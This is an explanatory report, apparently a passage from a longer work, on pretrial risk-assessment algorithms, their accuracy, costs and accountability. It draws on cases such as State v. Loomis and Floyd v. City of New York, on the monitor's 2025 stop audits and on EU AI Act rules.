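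| Outcome | Change from the judges' decisions |
|---|---|
| Failure to appear | −24.7% |
| Any new arrest | −11.1% |
| New arrest for a violent crime | −15.0% |
| New arrest for murder, rape or robbery | −13.3% |

Since all four fall, the algorithm does better than the judges no matter how a court weighs these outcomes. The choice of what to predict still matters a great deal. When the researchers trained a model on murder, rape and robbery instead, it cut arrests for those crimes by 57.3%, from 1.4% of defendants to 0.6%, and still did better than the judges on missed court dates. A court that cares mainly about serious violence would give up most of the possible reduction in those crimes if it ranked defendants by flight risk.

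These reductions all depend partly on imputed outcomes. Judges may be better at sensing who will be violent than who will forget a court date, which would make imputation less reliable for violent crime. Kleinberg and colleagues also note that jailing a drug seller prevents fewer crimes than the table suggests if someone else takes the seller's place. This problem affects arrests but not missed court dates.

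The checks can only cover what the court records, which includes the racial make-up of the jail but not whether a defendant has threatened a particular witness or looks after a sick parent. They also stop when the case ends, so they miss any later crime that jail causes or prevents. Like the records of police stops, they leave out deterrence. None of the four outcomes measures how detention affects the person detained.

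### What jail costs the defendant

On any given day, American jails hold about 470,000 people who have not been convicted (Albright 2025). Jailed defendants have worse prospects than released ones to begin with, so simply comparing the two groups would exaggerate the harm caused by detention. Researchers avoid this problem by using the differences between strict and lenient judges.

Stevenson (2016), in *Distortion of Justice*, used this method and found that detention raised the chance of conviction by 6.6 percentage points, in a population where about half were convicted anyway. Most of the increase, 5.3 points, came from guilty pleas by people who would otherwise have been acquitted, entered a diversion programme or had their charges dropped. One likely reason they pleaded guilty is that a plea can be the quickest way out of jail. Detention also added $128 in court fees and lengthened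 the average incarceration sentence by 140 days.

A 2018 study by Dobbie, Goldin and Yang also found that detention leads to more convictions, mainly through guilty pleas. To study employment, they linked more than 300,000 defendants arrested in Miami and Philadelphia between 2007 and 2014 to tax records, and counted people as detained if they spent at least three days in jail. Dobbie and Yang summarise the results in *The Economic Costs of Pretrial Detention* (2021). Three to four years after the bail hearing, detention had lowered the share of people with a formal job by 9.4 percentage points, a fall of about a quarter relative to the 37.8% of detained defendants who had one.

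However, the standard error is 5.7 points, so the data don't rule out an effect of zero. The often-quoted total of $29,000 lost per person is even less certain. It combines lost earnings ($18,961), unemployment insurance ($5,860) and tax credits for low earners ($4,180), and assumes that the yearly losses continue for a whole working life. The estimated loss of earnings is $948 a year, with a standard error of $1,128. Dobbie and Yang themselves warn that the estimates are noisy. It is plausible that jail makes it harder to keep a formal job, and this fits the evidence, but the average cost could be far from $29,000.

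These estimates are for defendants on whom judges disagree. They are relevant here because a new rule would mostly change decisions about such defendants. The estimates leave out harm to relatives, though more than half of the people detained before trial have children under 18.

### When the harms change the winner

The harms of detention affect the New York study's two main results differently. At the judges' rate of missed court dates, the algorithm jails 111 fewer people per 1,000. If the estimates above applied in New York, that would mean about 7 fewer convictions and 10 more people in formal work. Leaving out these harms therefore understates the gain.

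When the algorithm instead matches the judges' release rate, it jails as many people as they do, but the total harm is the same only if the people jailed under each rule have equally much to lose. In an invented court with 1,000 defendants, the judge and the algorithm each jail 200, and the judge tries to spare people with jobs.

| | Judge | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Missed court dates | 110 | 90 |
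| People in jail who had a job | 40 | 100 |
| Jobs lost, if one in four of them loses it | 10 | 25 |
| Total cost if only missed court dates count | 110 | 90 |
| Total cost if a lost job is as bad as two missed court dates | 130 | 140 |

The algorithm does better than the judge when only missed court dates count, but worse once a lost job counts for more than about 1.3 missed court dates. The New York algorithm had no employment data, so it could not have used a person's job as a reason to spare them detention.

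The omission could also work in the algorithm's favour. Dobbie and Yang report that detention did more economic damage to people with no offence in the previous year. An algorithm that relies heavily on criminal records might jail fewer of those people than judges do, and so do less harm while jailing the same number of people overall. The New York results don't show which of these happened.

### Whose failure would the decision prevent?

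So far, a high risk of missing court has counted as a reason for jail, which makes sense because jail is certain to prevent a missed court date. Liu and colleagues compare this to deciding whether to carry an umbrella. You need to know whether it will rain, but you already know what the umbrella does. A doctor choosing a drug faces a different problem, because how sick the patient is doesn't show whether the drug will help.

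Most alternatives to jail are more like the drug. Let *Y*(0) be what happens if the court releases the defendant without conditions, which is what *Y* has meant up to now, and let *Y*(1) be what happens if the court does something else, such as sending reminders, ordering supervision or setting money bail. The measure's benefit for people with record *X* is

Pr(*Y*(0) = 1 | *X*) − Pr(*Y*(1) = 1 | *X*)

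For jail and missed court dates, the second term is zero, so ranking people by risk is the same as ranking them by benefit. For a milder measure, the two rankings can be very different. In this made-up example, a court can afford to send 100 reminders and has two kinds of defendant, with the following rates.

| | Miss court without a reminder | Miss court with a reminder | Missed dates prevented by 100 reminders |
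|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetful defendants | 30% | 10% | 20 |
| Defendants avoiding the court | 60% | 58% | 2 |

A court that used a risk score to decide who gets reminders would send them to the people avoiding court. Even if the score were perfectly accurate, the reminders would have almost no effect on those people.

For a time, Cook County, Illinois, used a chart that recommended supervised release, which there meant electronic monitoring, for defendants with high PSA scores. Liu and colleagues estimated that supervision was slightly more helpful in preventing missed court dates for higher-risk defendants. But the effect differed substantially by race, and was larger on average for non-Hispanic white defendants. Choosing people by risk therefore didn't mean choosing the people supervision would help most. The researchers don't think these estimates are enough to base a policy on. Supervision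 also creates new rules for people to break.

Outside the courts, too, an American programme for unemployed workers used a score to send those likely to stay on benefits longest to compulsory employment services. Liu and colleagues describe a study in which the predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

There are still decent reasons to allocate help by risk. A county may think that help should go first to the people in most trouble, even if others would benefit more. Risk is also much easier to estimate than benefit, because benefit is the difference between a person's outcomes with and without help, and nobody sees both.

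### Predicting what happens under each decision

A court can't use a risk score to compare decisions unless it knows which decision the score assumes. In 2020, Coston, Mishler and colleagues proposed counterfactual risk assessments, which predict the outcome under a specified decision, such as release without supervision. Many tools are instead trained on past outcomes without accounting for what the court did in each case.

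Suppose a court supervised half of a group of similar defendants, and 10% of those missed court, compared with 40% of the others. A tool trained on everyone would put the group's risk at 25%. That is too low for a court that ends supervision, where the risk is 40%, and too high for one that supervises everyone, where it is 10%. Liu and colleagues use an existing term, "zombie predictions", for estimates that are too high because they predate a helpful reform. A pair of counterfactual scores would give the risk both with and without supervision, but this relies on the same assumption as imputation.

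*Triage Score*, the 2026 paper on the Utah trial, extends this idea. It uses four types of defendant, which Imai and colleagues call safe (no arrest under either decision), preventable (an arrest only without bail), backlash (an arrest only with bail) and hopeless (an arrest either way). A triage score is the set of predicted probabilities that a person with a given record belongs to each type. The court decides how bad each decision would be for each type, then picks the decision with the best expected result. An ordinary risk score is a special case that groups safe people with backlash people, and preventable people with hopeless people, because both types in each group have the same arrest outcome if released without bail.

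The data can't fully determine how many people belong to each type. If 40% of some group would be arrested after release and 30% after a demand for bail, the share of preventable people must be 10 percentage points larger than the share of backlash people. But the shares could be 10% and 0%, or 40% and 30%. Imai and colleagues avoid having to know them by requiring the loss from a decision to be the sum of two parts, one that depends on what happens under that decision and one that depends on what would have happened under the alternative. The average loss of a policy then depends only on the arrest rate under each decision.

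A stripped-down version, without the part for what would have happened, shows what changes. Let *p*₀ be the chance of an arrest after release without bail and *p*₁ the chance after a demand for bail. An arrest after release costs 1, bail itself costs *c*, and an arrest despite bail costs a further *k*. Demanding bail is better when

*p*₀ − *k* × *p*₁ > *c*

Deciding bail by risk score alone amounts to setting *k*, the weight given to arrests that happen after a judge demands bail, to zero. Suppose *c*, the benefit needed to justify bail, is 0.2, and bail would lower one defendant's risk from 40% to 30% and another's from 30% to 5%. With *k* = 0, the benefits are 0.40 and 0.30, so the judge should demand bail from both. With *k* = 1, the benefits are 0.10 and 0.25, so the judge should demand it only from the second, even though the first is riskier.

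Imai and colleagues tried this on the Utah cases by searching for the best rule with at most two questions in a row. When the outcome was failure to appear and they included a small penalty for regret, the best rule assigned cash bail much less often as they gave more weight to court dates missed despite bail. One would expect this if bail often fails to bring people back. They haven't built a triage score for a court to use, and a court that wanted one would first have to express its own values as numbers.

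### Why most flags for violence are wrong

The public worries most about violence, but it is rare. According to *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026), police in most places arrest 2% to 5% of released defendants for a violent felony before trial. At rates this low, even a useful score mostly flags people who won't be arrested for such a crime.

The share of flags that are correct depends on two numbers. One is the base rate, π, which is the share of all defendants who would be arrested for violence if released. The other is the likelihood ratio, LR, which is how many times more likely the score is to flag one of those people than to flag anyone else. Then

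share of flags that are correct = 1 / [1 + ((1 − π) / π) × (1 / LR)]

With a base rate of 3% and a likelihood ratio of 4, this gives 1 / (1 + 32.3 / 4), or 11%. At that base rate, 300 of 10,000 defendants would be arrested for violence. A score that flags 40% of them and 10% of everyone else flags 120 of the 300 and 970 of the other 9,700. So 120 of its 1,090 flags, or 11%, are correct, and a court that jailed everyone flagged would detain about nine people for each violent arrest it prevented. On the estimates given earlier, jailing those nine would also lead to about 0.6 extra convictions and 0.8 fewer formal jobs.

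A likelihood ratio of 4 is typical. Pollanen calculates 4.3 for the COMPAS violence score in Broward County and thinks current tools have ratios between 2 and 6. At a 3% base rate, the ratio would need to be at least 32 for half of the flags to be correct. A tool could get closer to that by flagging only the most extreme cases, but it would miss most of the people who go on to be violent. Rescaling the scores doesn't help, because it leaves people in the same order.

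Heavier policing can make the problem worse. It gives peaceful residents longer records, so a score that counts past arrests will flag more of them. In Pollanen's example of two equally violent groups, 64% of flags are correct in the lightly policed group and 11% in the more heavily policed group.

A 50% hit rate is only a convenient benchmark. The law hasn't settled how likely violence must be to justify jail, and someone who thinks a murder is far worse than detaining nine people could accept an 11% hit rate. The true base rate could also be higher than 3%, since the estimates come only from released defendants. Pollanen replies that doubling it to 6% would lower the required ratio only to about 16.

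Defenders of risk scores can fairly reply that judges face the same limit. As Pollanen says, the formula applies to any way of picking people out, including a judge's hunch. Judges sometimes have better evidence than a score does. A defendant who has just sent his ex-wife a death threat may be much easier to classify than one with three old convictions. But most cases lack such evidence, and a judge who jails people without it because he expects violence will usually be wrong about them too.

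The New York model trained on murder, rape and robbery shows that an algorithm can be much better than judges at choosing whom to jail and still be wrong about nearly everyone it chooses. If the people judges jailed would have been arrested for those crimes as often as the people they released, 1.9% of the time, then releasing all defendants would lead to the arrest of 19 in every 1,000. Judges jail 264 of the 1,000, including 5 of those 19. If the model chose the 264 instead, they would include 13 of the 19, more than twice as many. The other 251, or 95%, would not have been arrested for any of those crimes.

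## Accountability for decisions made with a score

A court that jails people because a score flags them for violence will be wrong about most of them. They need a way to challenge the decision, and someone has to be able to defend it.

In American courts the judge makes the decision and answers for it, and a defendant can ask a higher court to review it. But other people shape what the judge sees. A developer chooses which outcome to predict and how much each factor counts, and court staff enter the defendant's record. The developer, a government agency, or the two together choose the cut-off at which a score becomes a recommendation (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021, *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*). A defendant can rarely question any of these people. The judge may also feel less exposed, because a recommendation can shift the blame for a bad outcome, as may have happened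 in Kentucky.

### A prison sentence and a secret formula

The best-known American ruling on risk scores, *State v. Loomis*, concerned sentencing, not bail. Wisconsin prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, which rated him high-risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk scores. The two sentences totaled six years in prison and five under supervision.

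Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, treated the formula as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he therefore couldn't check whether the court had sentenced him on accurate information. He also objected to being judged by the behaviour of a group and to the use of his sex in calculating the score.

The state's Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. Writing for the court in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Bradley (2016) reasoned that Loomis could at least check what went into the score. His report listed 21 questions and their answers, including the number of times police had arrested him before, which was 12. He could also point to other evidence that the score was wrong. But he could not find out how COMPAS turned the answers into a score.

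The court did limit how judges may use COMPAS. They may consider a score, but they may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It can't be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision, and the judge must give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must also warn the judge that:

- the company has used its trade secret to avoid disclosing how COMPAS weighs the factors
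- the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals
- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high-risk
- nobody had yet tested COMPAS on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating
- the corrections department was the intended user, for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole

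The developer of COMPAS says he didn't design it for sentencing, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016).

These limits are hard to enforce. The trial judge had named the score as one reason for refusing probation, which is very close to using it to decide on prison. He later said the sentence would have been exactly the same without it, and the Supreme Court concluded that he had given it little or no weight. Nobody can test such a statement in a single case. In the Dane County trial, also in Wisconsin, judges agreed with the PSA's recommendation somewhat more often when they saw it. If that difference wasn't chance, the score changed at least five decisions in every hundred, but the judge in any one of those cases might sincerely believe it had made no difference.

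Two justices agreed with the result but wrote separately. Chief Justice Roggensack stressed that a judge may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. Justice Abrahamson wrote that the court had refused a brief from Northpointe, then repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and received few answers. She would have required judges to discuss a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. The two sides also disagreed about how COMPAS used a defendant's sex. Loomis believed it counted as a risk factor, while the state said COMPAS only compared each offender with others of the same sex. The court approved the use of sex without deciding which account was true. *Algorithmic Injustice*, a law journal article, argues that the ruling failed to protect defendants' right to due process.

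Loomis challenged the use of COMPAS only in sentencing, so the ruling doesn't settle what a bail court must do. The objection that a score ignores purposes of sentencing such as retribution is weaker at a bail hearing. But the hearing may last only a few minutes, which gives a defendant even less chance to check the score.

### What publishing the weights changes

Unlike COMPAS, which is secret, the PSA is open, and anyone can look up its factors and how many points each one adds. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the weights seem to come from a logistic regression, with the results rounded to whole numbers.

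| What a defendant might challenge | Secret formula, as in *Loomis* | Published points score |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded facts | Possible, if the report lists them | Possible |
| The weight of each fact | Not possible | Possible |
| The effect of a mistake in the record | Someone with the software must run it again | The lawyer can add up the points again |
| Accuracy in the local court | Requires a study with access to the scores | Anyone with the court's records can calculate the scores and test them |

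Suppose a file wrongly lists an extra missed court date. If a published score adds one point for each missed date and recommends bail at five points, a lawyer can show that the client's total should be four, below the cut-off. If the formula is secret, the lawyer can correct the record but can't tell the judge whether the correction changes the recommendation.

Publishing the weights doesn't make a score accurate. The PSA may have predicted poorly in Dane County, even though its weights were public. A defendant who can see the formula still doesn't know why a county chose its cut-off.

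Secrecy doesn't seem to make scores much more accurate either, since simple formulas such as the two-feature bail rule have done well. Ludwig and Mullainathan helped build a tool for New York City that used machine learning to find the weights but showed users a plain weighted sum. A company may have commercial reasons to hide its formula, but a court has little reason to accept the secrecy for the sake of better predictions.

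### Statistics as evidence against a city

In *Floyd v. City of New York*, statistics helped hold officials to account for decisions made without a score. Black and Hispanic New Yorkers sued over the police department's stops. After a nine-week trial, Scheindlin (2013) held the city liable for violating the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches and seizures, and the Fourteenth, which guarantees equal protection.

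The plaintiffs had to show an official policy, or a practice so widespread that it amounted to one, because a city isn't liable merely for employing an officer who broke the law. No court could examine 4.4 million stops individually, so the plaintiffs relied on the forms officers had filled in between January 2004 and June 2012.

Their expert, Jeffrey Fagan, sorted the stops by the reasons officers had ticked. Scheindlin found that at least 200,000 stops, about 5% of the total, lacked reasonable suspicion. She thought the real number was probably far higher, because Fagan had given officers the benefit of the doubt, for example when they ticked only "furtive movements" and "high crime area". In 2009, 36% of the forms didn't name a specific suspected crime. Officers found a weapon in 1.5% of frisks, and 88% of stops ended without an arrest or a summons.

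One officer testified that furtive movements could include changing direction or looking over one's shoulder. Scheindlin wrote that if officers think such behaviour justifies a stop, it is no surprise that stops so rarely produce evidence of crime.

She also judged 19 individual stops from the testimony of the people involved. In nine, the stop itself was unlawful. In another five, the officers had grounds for the stop but not for the frisk, and in the last five the plaintiffs failed to prove their case. There was no video, so she had to choose between conflicting accounts.

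Scheindlin said the case was not about whether stop-and-frisk reduced crime, because an effective practice can still be unconstitutional. She held the low yield of stops against the city only as evidence that officers had lacked good grounds for suspicion. She based her separate finding of racial discrimination on comparisons with local populations and crime rates.

### The monitor's review of 603 stops

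Scheindlin ordered that an independent monitor oversee the department, and the monitor is still reporting 13 years later. In *Thirty-First Report of the Independent Monitor*, published on August 17, Denerstein (2026) reviewed 603 stops that three kinds of specialised unit made in 2025. These units, which date from 2022, patrol in unmarked cars and mostly look for suspects themselves instead of answering emergency calls. Denerstein had told the department that 85% of their stops, frisks and searches must be lawful by the third quarter of 2025 and 90% by the end of the year.

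| Share that was lawful | Third quarter (goal 85%) | Fourth quarter (goal 90%) | All of 2025 | Other officers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 89.7% | 82.7% | 83.4% | 94% |
| Frisks | 76.3% | 66.3% | 68.6% | 83% |
| Searches | 69.4% | 56.8% | 61.7% | 79% |

The units met only one of the six goals, for stops in the third quarter.

For most of these stops, two members of the monitor's team separately compared the officer's report with the body-camera video, and the deputy monitor settled any disagreement. The department could then object before Denerstein made a final decision. Denerstein sampled the other 100 stops, made by the Community Response Teams, separately because the department had failed to audit them. The department had no chance to object to the findings on those stops.

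The true share of lawful stops may be lower than the table shows. The sample came from stop reports, so it leaves out unreported stops. Reviewers also accepted the officer's written reason unless the video clearly contradicted it, and some reasons looked copied. On January 7, 2025, officers from one team reported two stops 18 minutes apart. Both reports described a straight-edged object, at least three inches long, that weighed down the man's clothing and looked like part of a gun. The first man had no weapon and the second had a toy pistol. The same supervisor reviewed both reports. In February, the Independent Monitor (2026) had already complained that supervisors routinely approved unlawful stops, and that training without discipline didn't work.

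In *Special anti-crime NYPD units fail to meet goals* (DeStefano, 2026), the criminologist Chris Herrmann partly defends these units, saying they handle more difficult stops in higher-crime areas. The type of stop does seem to matter. When specialised officers acted on their own observations, 80% of their stops were lawful, compared with 93% when they responded to a radio call. But the type of stop doesn't explain everything, because even among stops officers initiated themselves, 14% of those by specialised units led to an arrest, compared with 24% of those by other officers.

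Lane (2026) reports in *NYPD's specialized units conduct unconstitutional stops at higher rate, court monitor finds* that a police spokesperson did not address the court monitor's specific findings but acknowledged that more work was needed.

### Legal review and hit rates

A legal reviewer asks whether the facts an officer knew beforehand justified the stop, so whether the officer then finds a gun doesn't change whether the stop was lawful. A hit-rate audit counts the results of many stops without considering the officers' reasons.

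Denerstein published both kinds of information for 365 stops that specialised officers initiated themselves because they suspected someone of having a weapon.

| Reviewers' judgement | Number | Arrests for having a weapon | Arrest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful stops | 309 | 27 | 8.7% |
| Unlawful stops | 56 | 2 | 3.6% |
| Lawful frisks | 217 | 21 | 9.7% |
| Unlawful frisks | 113 | 1 | 0.9% |

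The two methods agree in direction on average but often disagree about individual stops. An auditor who judged stops by whether they led to a weapon arrest would reject 282 lawful stops and approve two unlawful ones.

Denerstein argues that the low arrest rates support the reviewers' view that the unlawful stops lacked reasonable suspicion. The frisk figures are good evidence of a difference. The gap between lawful and unlawful weapon stops could easily be due to chance, although the gap is larger when all 603 stops and every kind of arrest are counted (23% against 10%). In a later report, filed on August 25, the Independent Monitor (2026) found that lawful frisks in the fourth quarter were 2.5 times as likely as unlawful ones to lead to an arrest.

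Hindsight may explain part of these differences. Reviewers watch the video, so they presumably see what the officer found. A reviewer who has just seen an officer find a gun may be more willing to believe that its outline was visible beforehand. A stricter test would have reviewers judge the stop from video that ends before the frisk.

### Whether a low chance makes suspicion unreasonable

Goel and colleagues estimated that many of New York's weapon stops had less than a 1% chance of finding a weapon. This is arguably a legal failing, because officers must have facts that point to a crime, and facts hardly do so if similar ones lead to a weapon in fewer than one in a hundred stops. Scheindlin reasoned similarly when she used the low yields of stops.

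One objection is that the form may leave out what a particular officer saw. Courts also haven't set a minimum percentage, and someone could argue that even a small chance of finding a gun is worth a brief stop. If the suspected crime doesn't involve a weapon, a frisk that finds no weapon is weak evidence that the suspicion was unsound.

A percentage test could also justify stops it shouldn't. The model's estimates depend partly on location, so a person could get a high score largely because of where they were. Scheindlin ruled that police may not target a racial group because its members often appear in crime data, however accurate the data are. A city might object that if a high score can't justify a stop without evidence about the individual, a low score shouldn't be enough to make a stop unlawful. A reasonable answer is that a lawful stop needs both evidence about the individual and some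 realistic chance that the suspicion is right.

The objection about missing information is strong for one stop but much weaker for thousands. In the earlier example, the model rated 1,000 stops at 0.7% and officers found 7 weapons. Whatever the officers noticed, at most 140 of those stops could have had a true chance of 5% or higher, because 140 such stops would be expected to produce all 7 weapons. At least 860 stops were therefore below 5%, though nobody can tell which ones. If a court thought a 1% chance was enough, up to 700 stops could meet that standard.

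Predicted chances are therefore better suited to a case like *Floyd*, which was about a department's practice, than to one person's complaint about one stop. A court would still have to choose the minimum, and the calculation assumes that the count of 7 weapons wasn't unusually high or low by chance.

### The dispute over using scores at all

Twenty-seven researchers from universities including MIT, Harvard and Princeton signed a public statement against pretrial risk tools in July 2019. They argued that the tools learn from records distorted by unequal policing, and that labels such as "high risk" make violence seem far more predictable than it is. They didn't think technical adjustments could fix these problems. The Pretrial Justice Institute, an advocacy group that had promoted risk tools as a replacement for money bail, withdrew its support in February 2020 after concluding that the tools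 couldn't be part of a fair pretrial system.

Ludwig and Mullainathan concede much of this. They write that many tools in use are no more accurate than people or change nothing, and that some are biased. For example, the same PSA score in Kentucky doesn't always correspond to the same risk for Black and white defendants. But they blame poor construction and weak oversight rather than prediction itself. Agencies often buy tools from vendors who know much more about them than the buyers do, and no regulator requires trials like those for new medicines.

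They also compare the tools with judges, who are inconsistent. One study they cite found that Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6% longer after unexpected losses by the state university's football team. A formula gives the same score for the same record every time. If it treats one group unfairly, an auditor can run it on thousands of cases, find the cause and change the weights, which nobody can do with a judge. This argument applies only if auditors have access to the formula, so it is a poor defence of a secret score.

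Their main example is the New York tool that they helped build, which the city introduced in November 2019.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Old tool recommended release | 32% | 41% |
| New tool recommended release | 83.9% | 83.5% |

The change shows that a city can remove a racial gap from its recommendations. Part of the change came from a new cut-off, with which the city aimed to release many more people without increasing missed court dates. A tool that recommends release for nearly everyone also leaves less room for a gap. After the change, judges still released white defendants 3 percentage points more often than Black defendants.

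The two sides disagree partly because they compare the tools with different alternatives. If a county that drops its score releases nearly everyone, the critics have a strong case. If it leaves the decision to judges alone, they will read the same criminal records, shaped by the same policing, and nobody will be able to inspect how they weigh those records. A county could also use a model only to audit its judges' past decisions, as researchers did in New York. That would provide some of the oversight that Ludwig and Mullainathan want without showing anyone a score at a hearing.

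### The rules in force in 2026

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. It exempts systems that help a human assess someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective facts linked to the crime. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists the Act as in force, and the ban has applied since February 2, 2025, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

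The Act allows some other predictive tools but classes them as high-risk. Its Annex III includes systems that police use to assess a person's risk of offending when the assessment doesn't rest solely on profiling, and systems that help judges research and apply the law. Developers of high-risk systems must document and test them, keep logs and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, and AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* gives the new start date for Annex III uses as December 2, 2027. The amendments did not roll back anything already in force, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, so the ban on predictions from profiling alone still stands.

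It's unclear how these rules would apply to an American-style bail score. The ban concerns predictions of crime, so it might not cover a score that predicts only missed court dates. A short points score that a clerk can add up by hand may not count as an AI system.

The United States has no comparable federal law on risk scores in court. The federal bail statute lists what a judge must consider but doesn't regulate scores. *Loomis* remains the leading ruling in Wisconsin. A 2019 Idaho law opened pretrial risk tools to public inspection, gave defendants the right to see the calculations behind their own scores, and barred developers from using trade secrets to block that access. New York's bail reform that year required that tools be tested regularly and that the studies be available to the public. Neither law requires evidence that judges make better decisions when they see a score.

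The Constitution still requires reasonable suspicion for street stops, and a federal court still supervises the New York police. Denerstein's new goal is for at least 90% of the specialised units' stops, frisks and searches to be lawful in both the third and fourth quarters of 2026.
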